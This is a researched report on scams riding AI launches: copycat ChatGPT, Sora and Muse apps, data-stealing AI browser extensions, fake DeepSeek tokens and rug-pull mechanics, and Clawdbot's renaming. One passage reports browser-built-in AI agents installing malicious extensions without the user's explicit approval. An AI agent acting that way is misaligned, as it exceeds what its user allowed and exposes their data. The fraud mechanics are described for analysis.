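On phones, the first wave of ChatGPT imitations mostly sold subscriptions. Sophos' *"FleeceGPT" mobile apps target AI-curious to rake in cash* uses the term "fleeceware" for apps that charge heavily for something available free elsewhere and push people into trials that turn into recurring payments. One example, an Android app named "Chat GBT" with a logo like OpenAI's, locked after three uses, then offered a three-day trial followed by a $10 monthly charge. The same developer's iPhone version cost $6 a week.

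A more successful app, Genie, charged $7 a week, or $364 a year. OpenAI's paid version of ChatGPT cost $20 a month at the time, or $240 a year, and the basic version was free. Genie took in over $700,000 in a month, according to the tracking company Sensor Tower, while the two "Chat GBT" apps together earned about $15,000. Genie did not have "ChatGPT" in its name, and it worked more or less as advertised for four questions a day, so it is a weaker example of impersonation than "Chat GBT".

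Store reviewers rarely rejected such apps, because the developers stayed just within the rules. The apps did not steal private data or attack the phone, and their prices appeared somewhere on the screen. Sophos also noted that the stores had a financial interest in the apps, since Apple kept 30% of subscription revenue in the first year and 15% after that. By the time of publication, Google had removed the apps Sophos reported, while Apple had acknowledged the report but taken no action. Sophos recommended that reviewers check whether a subscription is worth anything to the buyer, which is much harder to judge than whether an app contains malware.

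The ratings were little help to users. One store had thousands of brief four-star reviews and the other had dozens of fake five-star reviews, alongside complaints that the apps showed only advertisements or gave no answers. One developer answered a complaint by asking for five stars. Some apps asked for a rating before they had finished opening. According to MacRumors' *PSA* (2023), the researcher Alex Kleber traced dozens of nearly identical ChatGPT apps on the Mac App Store to a handful of developers, so a shopper comparing several apps might have been choosing among products from the same developer.

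### Sora and Muse

OpenAI released Sora, a social app for AI-generated video, on 30 September 2025. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI's Sora skyrockets to 3rd place on the App Store* reports 56,000 installs in the United States on the first day. BGR's *Beware Of Sora 2 App Clones Out In The Wild* explains that people needed an iPhone to install the app and an invitation to make videos, and that OpenAI offered it only in the United States and Canada. Other people who searched for the app could find only imitations.

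On 4 October, *Sora 2 clones start flooding the App Store worldwide* (Mendes, 2025) reported about a dozen apps named after Sora 2, the video model behind OpenAI's Sora app. One ranked ninth in the photo and video chart, and another had OpenAI's logo in its icon. All sold in-app purchases, and some had expensive weekly subscriptions. By 9:15 the next morning, the apps in the article had either left the store or gone back to their original names.

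Storyboard18's *Fake 'Sora' apps flood Apple's App Store despite crackdown*, using data from the tracking company Appfigures, reports that nearly all the imitations were existing apps whose developers renamed them right after Sora's release. Apple's reviewers had therefore first approved them under other names. A renamed app presumably also keeps the ratings from its previous name, which makes it look more established than the product it imitates.

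According to The Hans India's *Fake 'Sora' Apps Flood App Store*, people installed the imitations nearly 300,000 times on iPhone and Android, but just over 80,000 of those installs came after the official app's release. The most popular copy accounted for more than 50,000 of these. Reported revenue was about $160,000. If that covers all 300,000 installs, it averages roughly 50 cents each, which would mean that most people paid nothing and that some of the money came in before the official app existed.

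Publicity seems to have helped get copies removed. The copies in Mendes' article had several days to climb the charts, but disappeared or changed their names within a day of its publication. Others, including one with more than 6,000 installs, were still available on 10 October.

A similar case followed Meta's launch of Muse, a personal AI agent, on 8 September 2026 (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026). Ten days later, Muse was the top free iPhone app in the United States (Hall, *Meta's new Muse AI agent app overtakes ChatGPT as top iPhone app*, 2026). Meta had not put Muse in the Mac App Store, but an app named "Muse AI" was there and had reached 20th place. *Not Muse in the App Store* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the developer Jeff Johnson, who compared the two apps' descriptions. Meta's introduced "your personal AI agent that gets things done", and the copy's introduced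 "your professional AI agent that gets work done". Meta's description had the heading "Smart, but still learning", and the copy's had "Powerful, but still learning".

"Muse AI" was gone a day after Johnson's comparison circulated. None of the people quoted had established what the app did, although Tsai thought such apps were most likely meant to sell subscriptions.

Sora and Muse both had heavily publicized official apps, and copies of each did well where the official app was missing. This supports the demand explanation, because people were searching for the products by name. It also suggests that a limited release creates an opening for impostors, since the store has no genuine listing to show above the copy.

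Copycat apps also appear outside launch weeks. In April 2026, when there was no particular release to exploit, Tsai quoted another blogger who had found "AI Chatbot · Ask AI Anything 5.2" in sixth place among free Mac apps.

Johnson and a commenter on Reddit disagreed over what such cases reveal about store review. The commenter believed that Apple stops many scams before anyone sees them, so the few that become public are exceptions. Johnson, who finds scams easily without searching systematically, replied that most of those that get past review never receive public attention either. Tsai agrees with Johnson, reasoning that people notice the copies at the top of the charts because they are popular, and that review is unlikely to miss only the apps that later succeed. Tsai's reasoning is sound, but it doesn't show how many scams get past review. Apple has a rule against copycats, but in *Apple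 Guideline 4.1(a)*, a post on Apple's forum, a developer complains that reviewers applied it to an app with an original logo and left a closer imitation of Instagram in the store.

### Apps that change after approval

A scam from late 2026 that used Meta's name, though unrelated to AI, shows how an app can get through review and then steal accounts. On 30 November, Hussein Saleh searched the App Store for "ads manager", the name of Meta's tool for advertisers. The first result was a paid advertisement for a two-week-old app with no ratings and an icon like Meta's. Tsai (2026) quotes Saleh's findings in *Fake Meta Ads Manager in the App Store*. Apple had approved this app and others like it as harmless tools, such as a shop ledger. When a user opened one, it turned into "Meta Ads Manager", displayed Facebook's real login page and captured the logged-in session.

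Saleh found that the scammers had released 19 such apps within 12 days. Saleh had reported the same scheme in July 2025, and Apple had removed the earlier apps one at a time. Apple removed the 19 new apps on 2 December, a day after Saleh published the findings. Reviewers had judged the apps by what they did on the day of review, and Apple had sold the scammers a place above the genuine product.

Sophos warned in 2023 that some ChatGPT apps did little more than display a website, so the developer could make them harmful by changing the site, without changing the app. The same trick would work for a fake AI agent, and users would probably be less surprised by a login request, because agents often need access to other accounts.

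### Browser extensions and their ratings

A browser extension is a small program that adds features to a browser. People who install an AI extension usually want it to read the page they are on, so they have little reason to question a request for broad access.

DomainTools' *Deceptive Browser Extensions within the Google Store* (2025) describes a network of about 20 new websites promoting extensions in the Chrome Web Store, probably all by one author. Some extensions offered AI writing or chat, while others converted files or shortened links. "DeepSeek AI Chat", which used the name of a Chinese AI company, had at least 1,000 users and an average of 4.8 stars from four ratings.

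The author had also built a filter into the extensions that sent users who chose one to three stars to a private feedback form and those who chose four or five to the public review page. The public score would therefore have been misleading even if every real user had rated honestly. "DeepSeek AI Chat" sent the whole conversation to the author's server with every message. DomainTools did not consider the extensions overtly malicious, since a chat tool has to send messages somewhere, but users had no reason to expect that a stranger would receive them.

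A much larger theft of conversations came to light in December 2025. OX Security's *900K Users Compromised* identified two extensions that imitated a legitimate AI sidebar from a company named AITOPIA. The extensions asked for permission to collect "anonymous, non-identifiable analytics data", but every 30 minutes they sent the attackers the user's ChatGPT and DeepSeek conversations and the addresses of all open tabs. According to Security Boulevard's *Widely Used Malicious Extensions Steal ChatGPT, DeepSeek Conversations* (2025), the larger extension had more than 600,000 users and a "Featured" badge from Google. Its name included ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, so it could appear in searches for all three.

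Microsoft later detected activity from these extensions in more than 20,000 organisations. Users could turn off the data collection, but the next update turned it back on. Microsoft also saw some browsers with built-in AI agents download the extensions without the user's explicit approval, which it attributes to the extensions' convincing names and descriptions.

A fake Perplexity extension called "Search for perplexity ai" collected users' searches in 2026. Perplexity is an AI search service at perplexity.ai, and the extension used a domain that combined "perplexity-ai" with the ending .online. According to Microsoft (2026), the extension made itself the browser's default search provider, so anything the user typed in the address bar went first to the operator's server, letter by letter. The server recorded the search and the user's IP address, and the extension then forwarded the browser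 to a real search engine, where the user saw normal results. Microsoft found the server's code packed inside the extension, including the instructions to log every request, so the recording was deliberate. Microsoft found no proof of password theft.

Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* adds that shoppers would have seen a rating of 4.7 stars from 67 reviews and an install count of 10,000. Some of the reviews may have been fake, but real users could also have rated the extension highly, because its searches worked and it gave no sign that anything was wrong. Ratings can warn people about apps that overcharge or fail to work, as some of the ChatGPT apps did in 2023. They are much less useful against covert data theft, because the reviewers have not noticed it.

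Sophos found the extension at four of its customers, a small share of a year's cases, most of which involved fake installers. Google removed it from the store after Microsoft's report, but Malwarebytes' *Fake Perplexity Chrome extension spies on your searches* (2026) warned that people who had already installed it were still at risk.

Malware that takes control of the browser has also passed store review. In a 2026 study, Unit 42 described 18 high-risk AI extensions, most of which relied on general interest in AI rather than copying a particular product. One, "Chrome MCP Server - AI Browser Control", took its name from the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software. According to its listing, all data would stay in the browser. But once the user clicked "Connect", the extension opened a persistent connection to a remote server, whose operator could take screenshots,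 read the browsing history and run code on sites where the user was logged in. People who install a tool to let an AI control their browser expect to grant nearly all the access this extension required.

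## DeepSeek and the fake tokens of 2025

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its AI models openly, became famous in little more than a week. It released a new version of its chatbot app on 20 January, and the app soon overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States. *DeepSeek isn't China's only new AI model* (Lim, 2025) describes a "little-known" startup whose model could compete with OpenAI's at a fraction of the budget. On 27 January the Nasdaq fell 3%. Bitcoin fell 7% the same day, according to *Bitcoin tumbles amid broader market jitters over Chinese AI app DeepSeek* (McGrath, 2025), so many cryptocurrency traders first heard of DeepSeek when it was losing them money.

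A recent coin from another unlikely issuer also gave them reason to believe that an AI company might release one. Late on 17 January, Donald Trump's social media accounts announced an official meme coin, a crypto token with no product behind it, whose price depends on attention. Some observers assumed the accounts had been hacked, but the coin was real. Fortune (2025) reported that by the next morning its market capitalisation, the last traded price multiplied by the number of tokens in existence, had passed $6.75 billion.

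Tokens named after AI products existed before 2025. When Elon Musk announced the chatbot Grok in November 2023, traders created more than 400 Grok-linked tokens in a weekend, with a market capitalisation of over $10 million, according to Fortune (2023). Musk had said that Friday that his companies would never create a cryptocurrency. In 2025 a single DeepSeek token reached a market capitalisation almost five times as large.

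### The counts of January and February

The crypto security firm Blockaid had found at least 75 scam tokens by 27 January, three times as many as the day before, according to Invezz's *How scam tokens are cashing in on DeepSeek AI’s viral moment* (2025). The article doesn't make clear whether 75 is one day's new tokens or a running total. If it is a total, about 50 were new that day.

Invezz, citing the price tracker Birdeye, reported that the largest token reached about $48 million in market capitalisation. It then fell to $30 million, with more than 22,000 crypto wallets holding it. A second token peaked at $12 million or $13 million, depending on the report. *Fake DeepSeek Tokens Reach $60 Million In Market Cap* (Manning, 2025) apparently adds the two peaks together to get its headline figure, although the tokens did not reach them at the same time.

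Manning calls the larger token a rug pull, in which insiders sell their tokens or withdraw the trading funds and leave later buyers with nearly worthless holdings. Neither article identifies an insider sale or gives anyone's profits. Manning also says the token launched the day before publication, on about 28 January, but Invezz cites blockchain records showing that it was created on 4 January. Its creator may simply have put a DeepSeek name on a token early and waited.

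Fake websites multiplied at the same time. SecurityWeek's *Fake DeepSeek Sites Used for Credential Phishing, Crypto Theft, Scams* reported that the researcher Dominic Alvieri had found well over 50 active sites, plus more than a thousand domains probably being prepared for fraud. The count was as of "Wednesday", which must be 5 February, because *Threat Actors Use Fake DeepSeek Websites in Malicious Campaigns* (Constantinescu, 2025) repeated it two days later. Alvieri and others got some of the sites shut down, but dozens more appeared the next day. Some fakes were crude, such as a page for developers headed "Plateform", but the login pages that stole passwords were much more convincing and improved from week to week.

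The Chinese security company Qi An Xin counted 2,650 imitation websites that appeared between 1 December 2024 and 3 February 2025. ChainCatcher's *Warning* adds that large-scale registration began on 26 January, the day before the stock market fell. That timing fits the demand explanation, as the Grok registrations did. But the total includes names that people registered only to resell or to redirect traffic, so, like Alvieri's thousand domains, it is not a count of frauds.

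The sites also ran more kinds of financial scams than the ChatGPT copies of 2023. Cyble's *DeepSeek's Growing Influence Sparks a Surge in Frauds and Phishing Attacks* (2025) describes pages with a "Connect Wallet" button that displayed a QR code. Scanning the code gave the attackers access to the visitor's wallet. Another site, registered on 29 January, offered shares in DeepSeek ahead of a stock market listing the company had never announced. Others advertised a "DeepSeekAI Agent" token. Cyble checked the token's address and found that it was a honeypot, a token that people can buy but not sell.

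Investment scams using DeepSeek's name continued after the excitement of January 2025. In September, the crypto exchange MEXC relayed a warning from DeepSeek about impostors who used forged work badges and business licences to sell "computing power leasing" and "equity financing". In 2026, fake software named after the company's V4 model appeared.

### When DeepSeek denied having a token

Press reports give different dates for DeepSeek's statement that it had issued no cryptocurrency. Bloomingbit, relying on the Chinese outlet Sina Finance, dates it to 6 February. Invezz quotes a denial on X and dates it to 10 January.

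DeepSeek evidently made the statement more than once. Invezz and Manning both quoted the post on X in articles dated 29 January, so it cannot have first appeared in February, and Manning also places it "earlier in January". DeepSeek posted again on 28 January. This second message, which Benzinga reproduces, doesn't mention cryptocurrency. It says "we reiterate" that DeepSeek has only one official account on X, which suggests that an earlier post had already said so, as the one quoted by Invezz does.

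DeepSeek posted the February statement on the Chinese messaging service WeChat. Radio Free Asia's *DeepSeek warns of ‘misinformation’ about its AI chatbot amid bans* (2025) dates it to Thursday (6 February). The statement listed three official accounts, on WeChat, X and Xiaohongshu. According to The Standard's *Be wary of DeepSeeks fake accounts and scams says the AI startup*, DeepSeek added the denial of any cryptocurrency in a comment underneath.

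The best-supported date for the first denial is 10 January, although only Invezz gives the exact day. That was six days after the $48 million token was created and more than two weeks before its price peaked.

### How a token scam works

*From Hype to Collapse* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the usual sequence of a rug pull from 117 confirmed cases on Solana, a blockchain with very low fees that hosts much of the meme coin trade. The scammer first creates the token, which takes seconds and costs less than $20. This requires only a name, a symbol and a picture, and nobody checks the creator's identity or right to use the name.

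To make the token tradable, the scammer next opens a liquidity pool, a shared pot containing some of the tokens and some money, usually SOL (Solana's own currency) or a stablecoin (a token designed to stay at one dollar). Buyers put money into the pot and take tokens out, and sellers do the reverse. Software sets the price from the ratio of money to tokens in the pot, so a buyer doesn't need to find a seller. In return for the opening deposit, the scammer receives a claim on the pool's contents and can redeem it later.

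Scammers then promote the coin on X, Telegram and Reddit, buy likes from bots, and pay influencers or steal their accounts. They may copy the logo or name of something well known. They also trade the token among their own wallets to make it look actively traded, which is called wash trading. At an average fee of $0.00025 per transaction, 10,000 such trades cost about $2.50. Some scammers use a type of pool that can open with tokens and no money, so that every early purchase pushes the price up and the chart seems only to rise.

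The scammer can cash out in three ways. They can sell a large holding of tokens into the pool, which Chen and colleagues call pump-and-dump. They can redeem their claim on the pool and take the money out directly, which leaves the other holders with nobody to sell to. Or, if they kept the power to freeze other people's accounts, they can let victims buy but not sell. On Ethereum, an older blockchain, creators can write this restriction into the token's own code. Standard Solana tokens all run on the same program, so scammers there must rely on what they do with the token after launch.

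*From Viral to Void* (2026) divides a single case, the "Second Uncle Coin", into nearly the same steps: deployment, liquidity, fake trading and withdrawal.

Many of the coins start on Pump.fun, a site where anyone can launch a token within minutes. *The Memecoin Phenomenon* (2025) credits the site with preventing rug pulls, because its "fair launch" rule forbids advance sales and reserved shares for the team. But a creator can still buy first, at the lowest price and from several wallets. Chen and colleagues cite a report by the monitoring firm Solidus Labs, which found that up to 98.6% of Pump.fun tokens became worthless soon after launch.

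### What an insider can take out

Suppose that 1 billion units of a token exist and that its pool holds 200 million of them and $100,000. The price is $100,000 divided by 200 million, or $0.0005 per token. The market capitalisation is therefore $500,000, and an insider with 300 million tokens appears to own $150,000.

In the standard kind of pool, the number of tokens multiplied by the number of dollars has to stay the same after every trade (ignoring fees). If the insider sells all 300 million tokens, the pool will hold 500 million, and the rule determines how much money can stay in it:

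200 million × $100,000 = 500 million × $40,000

The insider therefore receives $60,000, not $150,000. The new price is $40,000 divided by 500 million, or $0.00008, and the market capitalisation has fallen by 84% to $80,000.

To see who paid, suppose the insider created all 1 billion tokens, opened the pool with 500 million tokens and $40,000, kept 300 million to sell, and left the other 200 million in a wallet that never trades. Outsiders then bought 300 million tokens from the pool for $60,000.

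| Moment | Tokens in pool | Dollars in pool | Price | Market capitalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider opens the pool | 500 million | $40,000 | $0.00008 | $80,000 |
| Outsiders have bought 300 million | 200 million | $100,000 | $0.0005 | $500,000 |
| Insider has sold 300 million | 500 million | $40,000 | $0.00008 | $80,000 |

The insider's $60,000 is exactly what the outsiders paid in. The insider can then also withdraw the original $40,000, and the outsiders will have lost everything. They lose $60,000, but the sale cut the token's market capitalisation by $420,000, seven times as much. Readers therefore can't tell how much the victims lost or the scammer made from a headline about a "$500,000 token".

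In real coins, the gap between market capitalisation and insiders' profit can be much wider. HAWK, a celebrity meme coin, briefly reached a capitalisation of nearly $500 million in December 2024 and then lost over 95% of its value. Fortune (2024) reported an estimate by the analytics firm Bubblemaps that insiders made $3 million, or 0.6% of the peak. At the same share, insiders would have made less than $300,000 from the $48 million DeepSeek token. This is only an illustration, because the share varies too much between coins to infer insiders' profit from capitalisation alone.

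The money buyers paid is a better measure. Blockaid examined 61 tokens that falsely claimed to be the official Trump or Melania coin and found that they had taken in $4.8 million from 12,641 wallets, or about $380 per wallet. That average is not an exact loss per person, because some buyers presumably sold in time and one person can own many wallets.

Some of the wallets may also belong to the scammer. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* (2026) traced payments to a network of about 250 scam domains, many of which used Musk's or Trump's name and promised to double any cryptocurrency sent to them. The two busiest Bitcoin wallets had received about 1.5 bitcoin, all of it from one address the scammer seems to have controlled. DomainTools could confirm only two victims, who had lost about $300 between them on a site selling a fake token. It suspects there were many more, because the network was too elaborate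 for such a small return. An older study, *Characterizing Cryptocurrency Exchange Scams* (Xia, Gao et al., 2020), found 1,595 domains that exploited the names of crypto exchanges such as Binance and linked scams of this kind to losses of at least $520,000.

### How many new tokens are rug pulls

Chen and colleagues also made the largest count for the months when the DeepSeek tokens appeared. Of 100,063 tokens that were new on three Solana exchanges between January and June 2025, they labelled 76,469 (76%) as rug pulls. They left out tokens that never got beyond Pump.fun, reasoning that nearly all of those fail anyway.

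Their software first set aside tokens that were still trading actively, then searched the rest for signs of the three ways of cashing out. It classified only 461 tokens as freezes, which required that a user's account had actually been frozen. It classified another 15,606 as liquidity withdrawals because an address linked to the creator had taken money out of the pool at a profit and trading had then collapsed.

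The remaining 60,402 tokens, almost four fifths of the total, were labelled pump-and-dump under a looser rule. The number of holders had to fall steadily, by more than 73% overall, and the pool's token balance had to fall as well. The rule required no evidence that an insider sold, so a coin that a few people bought and quickly abandoned could meet the holder test. The balance condition is also puzzling, because selling tokens into a pool raises its balance, as in the example above.

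Three researchers checked a random sample of 382 labelled tokens and found one error. However, they counted a label as wrong only if the token's history did not fit the definition or if later evidence cleared the token. The low error rate shows that the software applied the definition consistently, not that 76% of creators intended fraud. Missed rug pulls were more common, with nine slower ones among the 100 unlabelled tokens the team examined.

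Other definitions give different shares. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate of about 55% for new tokens or pools on Solana and one of up to 93% for pools on a single exchange. *Catching the Rug* (2026) counts a token as a rug pull if its value collapses beyond a set threshold or if nobody trades it for long enough. This definition also includes joke tokens that were launched honestly but failed to hold anyone's interest.

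The speed of these schemes is less open to dispute. The median time from a token's creation to the first profit-taking that the team linked to fraud was 35 minutes, and three quarters of the tokens reached that point within about an hour and a half. Among the 117 confirmed cases, the median token had nine holders, some of whom may have been the scammer under other names. The $48 million DeepSeek token, with its 22,000 wallets, was very unusual.

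Chen and colleagues estimate that 7,322 addresses cashed out at least $151 million. They call this conservative because it covers only profits they could trace to the creators of tokens and pools. But their numbers don't quite fit together. They report that 850 addresses received an average of $10,805 in stablecoins, which comes to $9.2 million, but they also say that one of those addresses alone received $10.6 million and that the total was $17.8 million. The $133 million paid in SOL implies a price of about $336 per coin, more than SOL cost at any time in those six months. The published total is therefore less exact than it looks, though the true total may still be above $100 million.

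Much of the activity was organised. The team found 78 large groups of linked addresses, 16 of which seemed to be one person launching token after token. The median group had launched about 50 tokens and made $5,052. The most profitable one made almost $1 million.

"AI", "agent" and "trump" were among the most frequent words in the tokens' names. Direct imitation was much rarer. The team found 1,030 tokens, just over 1% of the total, whose names closely resembled a known coin or brand, including "DeepSeek AI". Another 3,203 tokens imitated something familiar in their trading symbol but not in their full name. Only 14% of the tokens listed a website, and fewer than a third of those links led to a working site for the project. About 96% of the tokens therefore had no working website, so a search for lookalike domains would have missed nearly all of them.

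### Coins for every news event

Scammers can also use news other than AI launches to sell coins. DomainTools' *Scams and Malicious Domains Emerging from Breaking News* (2025), published in May, compared the DeepSeek episode with other events of that year, including the Los Angeles fires, the trade war and the war in Ukraine. The researchers had an AI system list events that had gone viral since 1 January, estimate when attention to each began, peaked and ended, and propose words that a scammer might use for each event. They then searched domain registrations and website titles for those words within the estimated dates and looked more closely at a selection of events.

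Meme coins were the most common scam the researchers found, ahead of fake donation appeals. Some sites combined the two, such as one that sold a coin named after the fires and collected money in the name of the American Red Cross. The study gives no totals for either type, so the ranking is only the researchers' impression. Their keyword search could only detect coins that had a website. Among the DeepSeek scams, they also found malware, including a browser extension that gave users real answers from DeepSeek while it fetched code from a stranger's server.

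DomainTools suspects that the same people were behind coins for unrelated events. Several sites had similar designs and wording, used the same hosting company (Vercel), registrar (Namecheap) and certificate issuer, and put the coin's name in capitals in the page title. A search for this combination turned up more coin sites, some named after cartoon characters or pure nonsense. The similar designs are suggestive, but the shared companies are weak evidence, because all three are popular and cheap or free, and thousands of unconnected people use them together. Still, the suspicion fits the groups in Chen and colleagues' data, which launched tokens in batches. If such groups are typical, DeepSeek's fame influenced their choice of name more than their decision to run a scam.

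The study's examples include a site for "gork", which it calls a suspected scam that exploited news about Grok. ForkLog's *Elon Musk Sparks Surge in ‘Gork Tokens’* describes Gork as a parody of the chatbot with over 116,000 followers on X. On 4 May 2025, Musk changed his X display name to "gorklon rust", and Gork coins shot up. The biggest reached $64 million, according to Bashir (2025) in *Elon Musk Triggers Meme Coin Rally With ‘Gorklon Rust’ Rebranding on X*.

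DomainTools, citing the news site Decrypt, gives gork's peak as $160 million. BeInCrypto wrote that gork had failed to reach $100 million, while a later article, MEXC's *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Did It Again!* (2026), reported that it had passed $130 million. DomainTools also states that fake DeepSeek coins "accrued" over $46 million before the scammers cashed out, but its source gave that figure as a market capitalisation.

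### Deceived buyers or knowing gamblers

Someone who bought a DeepSeek token was the victim of an impersonation scam only if they believed DeepSeek had issued it.

Some buyers clearly believed the fake tokens were official. ChainCatcher carried a warning from China's cyber police about "DeepSeek official groups", where organisers offered early access and courses, then sold a "DeepSeekCoin" and left investors with nothing. The fake websites that Cyble found also presented their token as DeepSeek's own. Oz Tamir, an analyst at Blockaid, told Invezz that an inattentive trader might easily mistake such a coin for a real one, because the Trump coin had been real. Manning cites a survey in which 40% of investors in the Trump coin said they had never held cryptocurrency before. Such newcomers would have had little chance of telling an official coin from a copy.

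Other evidence suggests that many buyers did not care who had issued the coin. Tamir also said that the tokens did little to imitate DeepSeek beyond using its name or the symbol SEEK, and that the scammers put more effort into promoting the coin as the next big thing through bots and paid advertising. Buyers kept trading after DeepSeek had denied any connection. Gork's name was openly a joke, so it could hardly have deceived anyone. By February 2026 the coin had fallen below $1 million. Musk then posted that Gork was returning, and within a day traders had pushed it up to $14 million. People who bought it that morning could see on any price chart how the previous rally had ended. Former New York mayor Eric Adams launched an "NYC Token" without a clear purpose in January 2026, and buyers briefly took it to $600 million, Schwartz (2026) reported. On this reading, buyers are betting that others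 will pay more tomorrow, and the name matters because it attracts attention.

The price movements fit both readings, that buyers were deceived and that they were gambling. Bloomingbit reports that fake DeepSeek tokens plunged after the company's February statement. Buyers who had believed the coin was official would have sold on that news, and so would gamblers, because a denial makes it harder to find a believer to sell to. The CLAWD token of January 2026, named after the agent that became OpenClaw, raises the same difficulty.

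Wallet histories could help separate the two groups. A wallet that has traded hundreds of meme coins probably belongs to a gambler, while one opened on 27 January to buy a single DeepSeek token probably does not. Blockaid's count of 12,641 wallets shows that the data exist, but the published figures do not break the wallets down this way.

Someone who buys a coin as a bet on attention, knowing that DeepSeek has nothing to do with it, can still be defrauded. They may assume that the trading volume comes from other people and that no single person holds a third of the supply. Wash trading and hidden insider holdings make those assumptions false. The impersonation attracts these buyers, but they lose money because they are deceived about the market. A company's denial does little to help them because they still don't know who holds the tokens.

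## Clawdbot's two changes of name, January 2026

Clawdbot, the AI agent now called OpenClaw, changed its name twice in three days while it was becoming famous, whereas DeepSeek kept its name throughout its sudden rise. Clawdbot's developer, code and users stayed the same, so the case comes closer than the others to showing what a name change does for impostors. But the project's following on GitHub also grew by more than half in those three days, which makes the effect of the name changes hard to separate from the effect of its growing popularity.

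Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer who had earlier sold a software company, wrote the first version in November 2025 so that he could reach an AI model through WhatsApp. Willison (2026) recovered the project's successive names from its version history, which stores the time of every edit. Together with Steinberger's posts and the project's own records, that gives the following sequence:

| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
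|---|---|
| 24 November 2025 | Steinberger starts the project as Warelay |
| 3 December | The name becomes Clawdis |
| 4 January 2026 | The name becomes Clawdbot |
| 27 January, 08:01 | The project announces the name Moltbot on X |
| 27 January, 08:59 | Steinberger asks for help recovering his GitHub account name |
| 27 January, before 16:26 | Steinberger disowns all crypto tokens |
| 27 January, 18:37 | An edit changes the heading of the project's GitHub page to Moltbot |
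| 30 January, 02:15 | An edit changes the heading to OpenClaw |
| 30 January, from about 04:00 | The team moves its accounts to the new name |

The two morning times on 27 January come from the posts' ID numbers on X, which encode when each was posted. It's FOSS links to both posts. The time zone also explains the conflicting dates for the second name change. Tenable's *From Clawdbot to Moltbot to OpenClaw* dates it to 29 January, and it was still the evening of the 29th in the United States when the switch began.

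The changes of December and early January caused no reported trouble. Steinberger dates the first popular videos about the agent to 1 January, so few people were watching before then. By 27 January the project had about 60,000 GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like or want to find again. Three days later it had more than 100,000, and OpenClaw's announcement of the final name gave a figure of 2 million visitors in one week. Fortune (2026) reports 145,000 stars by early February.

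### Anthropic's objection

"Clawd" was a pun on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and the two words sound the same. Accounts differ on when Anthropic objected. According to a history page in Moltbot's documentation, Anthropic's email arrived at 5am on 27 January and Steinberger had settled on a new name by 6:14.

Steinberger described a longer process in an interview a few weeks later (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for OpenClaw*). An Anthropic employee first wrote to him, in a friendly tone, that he had to change the name quickly. He asked for two days and slept badly for two nights while he looked for a name with a good set of available domains. He then learned from another email that the company's lawyers were getting uneasy, and took Moltbot, which he didn't much like, because he already had domains for it. The 5am email was presumably this second one, in which case Anthropic first objected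 around 25 January.

Secure Your Trademark's *Anthropic Forces “Clawdbot” to Rebrand as “Moltbot”* sets out the trademark owner's case. A company that ignores confusing uses of its trademark may find it harder to defend later. Names can conflict because they sound alike, so Steinberger's search for "Clawdbot" could not have cleared the name, even if nobody had registered that spelling. With 60,000 stars, the project was too prominent to overlook. Clawdbot also ran on users' own computers, often with Claude as its model, and some users had left theirs open to strangers on the internet. This gave Anthropic a good practical reason not to want people to think the program was its own.

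Steinberger had believed the name was safe. Briefly's *Clawdbot creator says Anthropic 'forced' him to rename the viral AI agent* quotes him from a podcast published three days before the change: "I looked it up. There's no trademark for this." He wrote that he was "not allowed to" shorten the name to "Clawbot". According to Briefly's *Clawdbot creator says Anthropic was 'really nice' in renaming email*, he was grateful that Anthropic had sent an employee and not its lawyers.

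Anthropic had the stronger case on the name, since Steinberger had deliberately punned on the name of a product in the same field. Steinberger had a better argument about the transition. He told the podcast that he had to hand the old domains to Anthropic and could not leave redirects on them, so people who followed an old link would soon get an error page. They would then search for the project and might find a malicious copy. For Anthropic, however, a redirect would keep using the disputed name to send visitors to somebody else's product. Steinberger admitted that he had not researched the law much, and his is the only account of these terms. Anthropic could have put a notice with the new name on the old address, but it is unknown whether anyone suggested this.

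### How strangers got the old account names

When the owner of an X or GitHub account changes its name, the account keeps its contents and followers, but the old name may become available to others. Steinberger had prepared an empty X account to take over @clawdbot and had both accounts open in separate browser windows. He renamed the real one to @moltbot, then switched windows to claim the old name. That took about five seconds, and somebody else had already claimed it. Moltbot's history page attributes this to bots and adds that the new holder immediately posted a crypto wallet address.

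On GitHub, Steinberger accidentally renamed his personal account, steipete. By the time he noticed, about 30 seconds later, a stranger had taken that name too. On npm, a registry from which programmers install JavaScript code, he had reserved an account but not the main package name. Somebody else registered that name during the minute or so it took him to upload the program.

Many reports described this as hijacking. Fortune wrote that people associated with cryptocurrency had "briefly hijacked" Steinberger's accounts, and Okoth (2026) wrote in *ClawdBot Creator Disowns Crypto After Scammers Hijack AI Project Rebrand* that someone had taken over his original GitHub account. In his own statements, Steinberger says that strangers claimed the names after he had released them, and he mentions no stolen password or break-in.

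MEXC and Malwarebytes both reported that the project's GitHub organisation, the shared account that holds the code, was affected. Steinberger also corrected this error on the day itself, writing in a post reproduced in IBTimes UK's *Moltbot Is Here* that the problem "only affected my personal account, not the org".

Tenable's statement that the scammers promoted tokens to the project's "more than 60,000 followers" is probably wrong as well. The followers on X would have moved with the real account to @moltbot, and 60,000 was the number of GitHub stars. The scammers gained the existing links, so anyone who clicked on @clawdbot in an older post or article, or on a link to Steinberger's GitHub page, would have reached an account run by the scammers.

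It is less certain what those visitors found. Steinberger said in the interview that both captured names were used to spread malware as well as to promote tokens, but his posts from 27 January and that day's press coverage mention only tokens.

GitHub restored Steinberger's name within hours, although its staff ran into software bugs because such cases are rare. X took about a day, and the npm problem was harder still because a different team handled it. Steinberger had friends at X and GitHub who pushed for a solution, and a developer without such contacts would presumably have waited longer.

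### The CLAWD token

Crypto traders had been contacting Steinberger about coins like CLAWD for days before the name change, according to CryptoNewz's *Fake ‘ClawdBot’ AI Token Hits $16M Before 90% Crash*. Steinberger also remembers that, before the change, people were posting about tokens in the project's chat server every half hour, although its rules banned the subject. They had done the same with an earlier project of his, on a smaller scale. Several reports nonetheless give the impression that the name change produced the CLAWD token. MEXC wrote that fake CLAWD tokens appeared within hours of the change, and Binns (2026), in *OpenClaw and Moltbook*, wrote that scammers launched the coin while the name was being changed.

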